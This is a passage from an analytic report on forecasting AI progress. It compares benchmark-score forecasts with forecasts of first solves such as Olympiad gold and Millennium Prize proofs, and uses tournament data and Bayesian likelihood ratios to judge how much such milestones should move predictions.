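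Contact precision would have been a poor guide to the 2020 results, although it had risen faster than any other measure. Its log-odds rose by about 0.9 in each of the two contests after 2014, and another such rise would have taken precision from 70% in 2018 to about 85% in 2020. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*, which gives a slightly higher figure for 2018, reports that precision rose only from 74.4% to 75.1%. Meanwhile, the accuracy of complete structures jumped. AlphaFold 2 produced three-dimensional positions directly, so the accuracy of a separate list of contacts had become a less useful measure of progress.

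In 2005 the organisers noted that average scores for difficult targets with known relatives had roughly doubled since 1994, and that another decade at that pace would produce excellent models. Progress then slowed, so a forecaster who ignored T0281 and extrapolated this trend would also have expected too much by 2014.

The 2014 first solve also did not clearly come before the rise in average accuracy, since both happened in the same contest. Kinch and colleagues compared the best models with those from a server whose method had not changed since 2008, which let them allow for differences in the difficulty of the targets. On average, the best models scored 1.6 times as high as the server's in 2012 and twice as high in 2014. T0806 gave researchers a clear case they could examine to find out why accuracy had improved.

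### What the method reveals about a first solve

The accurate models of T0281 and T0806 came from the same group, the same contest and partly the same program, but only the second was soon followed by similar successes. A forecaster could not have told from the scores which success would generalise. It was more useful to know what each one had depended on, and whether researchers would soon have more of it. The 2004 model depended on a search that became much harder with every added residue, while the 2014 model depended on a collection of sequences that was growing quickly without any effort from the people predicting structures.

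Forecasters could have known this at the time. The 2005 CASP paper reported that models of large template-free targets were still very poor, and Ovchinnikov and colleagues published their tests on other protein families before the 2016 contest. For a first solve in mathematics or cybersecurity, a description of the method and trials on harder or different tasks might provide similar evidence.

This is only one pair of successes, though, and their different outcomes are easy to explain in hindsight. Experts who studied the methods at the time could be wrong about which approach would matter. In 2008 the CASP organisers added a category for refining models because they thought physics-based methods, or something similar, would be essential for atomic accuracy. T0281 seemed to support that view. After AlphaFold 2, the organisers concluded that they had probably been wrong.

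Studying the 2018 version of AlphaFold would not have been enough to fully anticipate the 2020 version. DeepMind switched to a different kind of neural network and trained it to produce the structure itself rather than a set of distances. Understanding how a system achieved a first solve can help forecasters judge how far that method will go, but they can't use it to predict when someone will find a better method.

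## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels: predicting milestones and reacting to them

AlQuraishi's forecast about protein structures came from one expert. Forecasting tournaments and expert panels collect many predictions in advance and keep the bad ones on record, so they are better evidence of how well people foresee progress in AI. Some of their questions are about the average score AI systems will reach on a benchmark, and others are about whether an AI system will do something for the first time. Panels that repeat their questions also show how much forecasters changed their minds after a first solve.

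### Forecasts of benchmark scores

In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened.

| Benchmark | Best score at the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
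|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after OpenAI announced o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cyber security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human baseline = 1) | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |

Forecasters were furthest off on Cybench, where they expected only about half the actual gain in log-odds. Epoch AI suggested two reasons, based on the few dozen written explanations. Some respondents stressed how hard the tasks were but didn't extrapolate the existing trend. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores that might make their models look dangerous.

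The forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, although faulty answer keys were probably holding the published score down.

The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was that a single model would solve 88% of the problems, which was seven points too high. But when Epoch AI reviewed the survey, models had together solved 87% of the problems at least once.

Most other groups have underestimated benchmark scores. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, commissioned forecasts for MATH and MMLU in 2021. His *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the first year's results were in the far right tail of the forecasters' distributions, and that the experts he spoke to had also expected slower progress.

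A larger test came from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. In 2019, the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the site, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto (2023) found in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Taken together, the questions showed no evidence of bias. The forecasts only narrowly beat chance, and having more forecasters on a question didn't make its forecast more accurate.

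More recent forecasts missed by larger margins. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys a few hundred computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from the AI industry, as well as members of the public and about 60 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting competitions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030. By September 2026 the best score was 94% (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*), although the corrected answer keys account for some of the rise.

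Benjamin Todd, a panelist who writes about AI, expected 32% by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but models had passed 32% by the end of 2025. He gives two reasons for his errors. He didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that on a logarithmic scale a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%.

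A few forecasters have overestimated AI progress. The scenario *AI 2027* describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that the measurable quantities in the scenario had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% after more data came in.

### Forecasts of firsts

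The best comparison between forecasts of benchmark scores and forecasts of a first solution comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts answered questions in 2022 about threats to humanity. Four of the questions with known answers concern AI benchmarks or contests. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

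| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both gave the gold medal a much lower probability than the three scores, to which experts assigned 30% on average and superforecasters 12%. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could advance abruptly, had put the chance of a gold medal at only 16% in a bet that Paul Christiano described in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

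These forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50, and they overestimated the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air. The experts' knowledge of AI did not help them much, as the two groups were about equally accurate on short-term questions overall. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a formula that extended the current trend.

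Forecasts of a first could be fairly accurate when made much closer to the event. In March 2025 the median answer to Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024) was December 2025. Experimental models reached gold in July 2025, though the question required a publicly available model. By March these forecasters knew that AlphaProof had come close to gold in 2024, whereas the tournament's participants had made their forecasts before that result.

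The LEAP survey conducted between August and September 2025 included a harder question about the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public responded to the survey. The median expert gave about 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Experts disagreed widely, with a quarter of them above 81% for 2040 and another quarter below 30%.

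OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem a year later, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November 2026. Spread evenly over the years to 2030, the panel's 20% would have implied about a 4% chance of a solution within the first year.

The wording of the question complicates this result. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognises the solution, which it does no sooner than two years after publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explained that this rule let him cut his forecast for 2027 to 2%. The only prize awarded so far came seven years after publication. A similar delay would push recognition of a 2026 proof past 2030, and the forecasts for 2030 would count as correct even if AI had produced the proof in 2026.

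If we count only solutions that the institute could recognise by 2030, the panel's 20% still implies only about a 7% chance in the first year. The rule therefore explains some of the panel's caution, but not most of it. Mayland gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His biggest reason was that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland suspected that other panelists had given this statement less weight or had never seen it.

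AI researchers had expected an even longer wait. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median prediction for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem of this kind was about 2054.

### Whether firsts are harder to predict

These misses are easy to collect because they were surprising. If a forecaster gives 10% to each of ten unrelated firsts, there is a 65% chance that at least one will happen. An article that covered only that one would make even a well-calibrated forecaster seem poorly calibrated.

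Correct forecasts that a first would not happen get little attention. In January 2025, forecasters answering the Metaculus question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* gave a 0.8% probability of a solution before July 2025, and no AI system solved one by then. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a mistaken forecast by Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% probability that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve such a problem during 2025.

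A fairer test is to list firsts in advance and later score every one. Ajeya Cotra, who finished third in the AI Digest survey, published ten such forecasts in January 2026. In each of five areas, Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of doing one task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing a harder one. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives the forecasts' status on 13 August.

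| Area | Task given about 80% | Status | Task given about 20% | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon, as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Slay the Spire 2, as well as a top player with 50 hours' practice | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Coherent four-minute story | Not yet | Ten-minute film of festival quality | Not done |
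| Designing games | Simple visual novel with two hours of play | Probably done | Excellent game with ten hours of play | Not done |
| Mathematics | Hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra's probabilities implied that AI would do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. By mid-August it had done about three of the easier ones and arguably one of the harder ones. Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted, but the total was not far from what the probabilities implied. Only mathematics was clearly ahead, while logistics and video were roughly on schedule. The journal paper result was ambiguous because of AI's poor writing, not its mathematics.

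Two other sets of forecasts are less direct tests. One is the AI Digest survey, which asked whether OpenAI would raise the official risk level of its models in four areas. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its rules and raised the level in the other three areas, where the median forecasts of an increase had been 65%, 60% and 30%. These forecasts did slightly worse overall than answering 50% every time, with most of the error coming from the 30% forecast about biological and similar weapons.

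The other set comes from a Metaculus tournament that began in late 2019. Prieto looked at the 23 yes-or-no questions with known answers and found no bias in the forecasts, and very weak evidence that forecasters were underconfident, meaning that they stayed too close to 50%. Not all of these questions were about firsts.

These records don't show that people generally fail to anticipate first solutions more often than gains in benchmark scores. In mathematics, forecasters underestimated both, as the LEAP forecasts of FrontierMath and the Millennium problems illustrate. Much of the error about first solutions may therefore come from expecting slow progress overall, which forecasters could have corrected by watching average scores.

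Todd describes a second error that average scores would not have corrected. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new ideas, and he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027. The first solutions to open problems were direct evidence about the size of that gap, but forecasters had to notice them and decide how much weight to give them.

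### How AI researchers and the panel changed their forecasts

AI Impacts has repeatedly asked AI researchers when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical to those in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so we can compare the answers.

In 2016 the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2061. That date moved to 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports the 13-year shift between the last two surveys.

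The timing of these changes doesn't suggest a strong reaction to first solves. The six years with almost no change included AlphaFold 2 and the version of AlphaGo that learned without human games. The year with the large change included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which stood out for their range of abilities rather than for solving one famous problem. But ordinary people could use these systems, which may have made the systems more persuasive than a published result.

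Part of the shift may also come from the choice of respondents. Invitations to the 2023 survey went to researchers who had published in any of six conferences and journals, up from two, and about four times as many people took part. The wording of the question made an even bigger difference than the year. In the 2023 survey, the 50% date for machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply was 2047, but the date for being able to fully automate every occupation was 2116, even though the second might seem to follow from the first. This 69-year gap is five times the change between the two surveys, so we should be careful about interpreting that change as a reaction to milestones.

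LEAP avoids the first of these problems by surveying many of the same people again. In the summer of 2025, it asked panelists about the overall impact of AI by 2040, and it repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Panelists divided their probability among levels of a scale on which 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the averages for people who answered both times.

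| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Individual changes partly cancelled out. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both surveys, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one level, while most stayed within one level of their first forecast. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%.

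The nine months between the surveys included the Olympiad gold medals, the first AI solutions to open problems and several new models, so we can't attribute the change to any one of them. We can rule out the most famous mathematical results, because the second survey closed nine days before OpenAI announced its disproof of the unit distance conjecture.

The panelists' reasoning on the Millennium question helps explain why a first solve might have little effect. Mayland considered FrontierMath somewhat relevant, but doubted how much one could infer from benchmarks about problems that require deep thought over long periods. He also tried to correct for his own sense of difficulty, because some things that people find very hard can be easy for AI. Two forecasters can therefore agree that AI has solved a new problem but disagree about which other problems are similar to it.

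### A trend forecast that one model nearly ended

The same 2026 survey asked about METR's time horizons, using an 80% success rate rather than 50%. When the survey opened, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Superforecasters expected 3.5 hours and the public expected 3.

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, with a horizon of three hours and six minutes. This was just short of the forecast for the end of the year, which was more than seven months away.

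The expert forecast implied that the time horizon would double about every seven months, which matches METR's older estimate of 212 days. If the panelists had used the 3.6-month doubling time that METR later estimated for the 50% horizon, they would have forecast about 7.5 hours. Todd predicted six hours. The panelists' error came from extending the wrong trend, so they could have corrected it without seeing a first solve.

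Trend data led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) to revise their forecasts substantially in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. All the forecasters in the group now expected AI to replace a leading company's entire human research staff in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Daniel Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish, had given an even chance of this happening before 2029.

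They published this change on 10 November, five weeks after OpenAI's October release and ten days before the Riemann proof. They attributed it to the speed of research at one company, though they may also have paid attention to the mathematics. A reader who saw only the dates could easily have credited the mathematical results with moving the forecast.

Other people have reacted directly to new kinds of success. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher who had expected progress in 2026 to be slightly slower than in 2025 came to expect considerably faster progress after seeing AI complete very large software tasks whose results are easy to check. One reason was that more useful AI speeds up AI research, so the successes could help cause later progress as well as signal it.

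Robert de Neufville, a professional forecaster, had doubted that language models could compete with the best human forecasters because they didn't seem able to produce ideas close to the limits of human knowledge. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that the models' solutions to important open problems removed that doubt. By then he also had more direct evidence. AI systems held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus competition, and the Forecasting Research Institute had announced that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its own test.

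### Metaculus forecasts before and after the mathematical results

Metaculus keeps a history of its forecasts, so readers can look for changes around a dated milestone. The table shows two questions: when an AI system working independently will settle a Millennium problem and have its proof published in a peer-reviewed journal, and when anyone, human or AI, will settle the Riemann hypothesis.

| Date of forecast | AI solves a Millennium problem | Riemann hypothesis resolved |
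|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | December 2033 | – |
| July 2025 | – | April 2044 |
| November 2025 | June 2035 | – |
| June 2026 | December 2035 | – |
| July 2026 | – | 2040s |
| Mid-November 2026 | – | 2035 |

Between January 2025 and June 2026, the forecast date for AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem moved two years later, even though AI won its first Olympiad gold medals and solved its first open problems during that period. In Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), forecasters lowered the chance of success before 2030 from 39% to 26.5% over the same months.

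We would expect most of this from the passage of time alone. Someone who believes there is a 10% chance of a solution each year will always put the median date about six and a half years away, so the date moves a year later for every year without a solution. If forecasters had kept the yearly chance implied by their first answer, their probability for 2030 would have fallen from 39% to about 30%. It fell slightly further, so these figures show no sign that the first solves raised anyone's expectations.

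One reason may be that few people were paying attention. The question had 14 forecasters in January 2025 and 17 in June 2026. A more popular one, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), had 230 forecasters and stood at 38% in November 2025. That probability concerns who will solve the next problem rather than when, so it could rise just because forecasters expected less from humans.

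Forecasts can also contradict one another when few people contribute to them. The April 2044 median for the Riemann hypothesis, which appears beside casens' *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (2021), came from 65 forecasters. A few months later, 21 forecasters on a separate Metaculus question put the same event in December 2059. On a play-money market, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, the probability of a proof in which AI had some part was 11% in October 2025. This rose to 23% by February 2026, after AI had solved several Erdős problems, but the market had no more than about 20 traders.

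The Metaculus forecast for the Riemann hypothesis moved from the 2040s in July 2026 to 2035 in the days before the proof. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that many users rarely update their answers, so the up-to-date expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but still well after 2026. Häggström (2026) reports in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that Terence Tao had suggested 2050 only a month earlier.

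During those months OpenAI announced the ten August results, the Navier–Stokes proof and the October release, and launched GPT-6 Astra. Forecasters therefore had several first solves, a new model and higher benchmark scores to react to at once. To separate these influences, we would need regularly updated forecasts from the days immediately before and after each event.

The October release may also have contributed to the November proof. According to Mowshowitz, Alpöge's own timeline of the work begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October. This makes a connection more likely than one would expect for results from two competing companies. When one first solution supplies a method for the next, its value as a warning comes partly from that method, as well as from what it reveals about AI's ability.

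The clearest reaction to a milestone came after the Riemann proof. Traders had put about a 5% chance on someone settling the P versus NP problem before 2028. P versus NP, another Millennium problem, asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Within about a week of the Riemann announcement, the price implied more than 50%. Mowshowitz called this an overreaction, but thought 5% had been too low. The programmer and writer Patrick McKenzie declined to trade, partly because the buyers might have heard more about unpublished work than he had. If so, some of the rise was a reaction to rumours rather than to the Riemann proof.

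### How much a first solve should change a forecast

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a first solve should change their estimated probability of a capability jump. This requires estimating the probability of a jump before the news and how much more often first solves happen when a jump is near than when it isn't.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance of a capability jump within a year. If a jump is that near, there is a 60% chance of seeing a first solve this quarter, and if it isn't, the chance is 20%. First solves are then three times as likely when a jump is near. In 100 such situations, we would expect the following:

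| | First solve | No first solve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump within a year | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| No jump within a year | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

After a first solve, the chance of a jump more than doubles, to 43% (12 out of 28). False alarms still outnumber correct warnings, 16 to 12, because most situations don't lead to a jump.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying these odds by three, the likelihood ratio, gives 3 to 4, or a probability of 43%. The table shows the results for other starting probabilities and ratios.

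| Chance of a jump before the first solve | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 3 | Ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 14% | 34% |
| 20% | 27% | 43% | 71% |
| 50% | 60% | 75% | 91% |

On this calculation, the move in the P versus NP market was very large. To go from 5% to 50%, traders would have had to believe that the Riemann proof was 19 times as likely if someone was about to settle P versus NP as it was otherwise. A ratio of three would have justified a rise to only 14%. If the right starting point was 15%, a ratio of about six would have justified 50%.

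No tournament or panel has measured the ratio for first solves, since that would require counting them both before jumps and at ordinary times. The number three is only an illustration. But in some circumstances a forecaster should clearly use a smaller ratio.

A first solve can't raise a forecaster's belief in a capability jump by much if the forecaster already thought the solve was likely. The new probability of a jump can't exceed the old one divided by the probability the forecaster had given the solve. Burnham gave AlphaProof alone a 70% chance of Olympiad gold in 2025, so a gold medal by any AI could raise a 20% belief in a jump to 29% at most. He also had evidence from already public models. In tests that Epoch AI describes, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved a medium-difficulty problem from the contest when evaluators took the best of four attempts, and came close to full marks on two others.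 The superforecasters who had given the medal a 2.3% chance had reason to change their minds much more, though mainly by correcting their view of how quickly AI was improving.

A forecaster should also use a smaller ratio if developers made many attempts. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of solving any one open problem if no jump is near and a 0.3% chance if one is. If it tries a single problem and succeeds, the ratio is three. If it tries 4,000 problems, the chance of at least one success is 98% in the first case and almost 100% in the second, so learning only that it solved at least one gives a ratio of about 1.02. A 20% forecast should hardly change. The number of successes would still be informative, because we would expect about four in the first case and 12 in the second.

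Several first solves by one model can overlap as evidence. Five independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of three, would raise a forecast from 20% to 98%. But if all five came from the same improvement in the model, the last four would add little to the first. A forecaster who treated each of OpenAI's hundreds of October results as independent would have become certain of a jump almost immediately.

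A problem that people named long in advance deserves a larger ratio than one that a company picked from its successes. Yudkowsky argued after the Riemann proof that earlier results might have reflected AI choosing famous problems that happened to suit it. That explanation didn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which people had singled out as a warning sign for decades. Forecasters still need to decide what the proof is a warning of, since few people had said how soon they expected other abilities to follow.

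Häggström discusses another possible reply, that the Riemann hypothesis was easier than people had thought, which would make its solution weaker evidence of AI's ability. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, accepted that this might be true but replied that much more efficient AI algorithms might then also be easier to find than expected. A simpler human proof would support the view that the hypothesis was easier than thought. Soares's suggestion would gain support if AI soon found large improvements in AI research.

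Cotra gave a similar reason for caution about other milestones. The tasks on the January list had to be easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI. Cotra therefore did not think that AI completing the listed tasks ahead of schedule should automatically raise the probability of much larger events, such as AI taking over AI research.

### Why revisions should average zero

A forecaster who reacts correctly to first solves must also react when none appear. In the example with 100 situations, the chance of a jump falls from 20% to 11% after a quarter without a first solve, since a jump follows in only 8 of the 72 situations where this happens. Before the quarter begins, the forecast has a 28% chance of rising 23 points and a 72% chance of falling nine, so its expected change is zero.

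The same holds for any coherent forecaster, whatever the evidence. Someone who expects to raise a forecast from 20% to 30% next month already believes that the evidence supports 30% and should forecast 30% now. Only news that the forecaster can't predict should change the forecast.

The average revision can be zero even if most revisions go in the same direction. A forecast about a rare event typically falls a little whenever nothing happens and rises a lot when something does. In the example, three consecutive quarters without a first solve would happen more than a third of the time, and each of those quarters would correctly lower the forecast.

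One long climb doesn't prove a mistake either, because a forecast that started at 20% has to end at 100% if the event happens. But a coherent forecast that starts at 20% will reach 80% no more than a quarter of the time. A forecaster who put many separate questions at 20% and then raised half of them to 80% had been too cautious.

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI benchmark results, including MATH and MMLU scores in 2022, several benchmarks in the Metaculus tournament, and FrontierMath in the LEAP survey. This suggests that they reacted too little to evidence of faster progress, perhaps because they compromised between the old and new trends, as Todd did. A forecaster in that position should raise the forecast until it seems as likely to be too high as too low, without waiting for another surprise.

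The pattern is weaker evidence than it would be if the questions were independent, because all the benchmarks depend on the same models. If general progress is faster than forecasters expected, they will be wrong about mathematics, programming and reading in the same year. The successive surveys of AI researchers are even harder to interpret, because they polled different groups of people and because even a coherent forecaster's median date can drift as time passes, as the median did in the Metaculus question about Millennium problems.

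The AI Digest survey suggests that forecasters can correct the error. Its respondents expected large gains on every benchmark, and their medians were too low on some and too high on one. Todd reports that his forecasts improved after the end of 2025, once he accepted the faster trend. Forecasters who have made this correction will find many first solves unsurprising, so each one should change their forecasts less.
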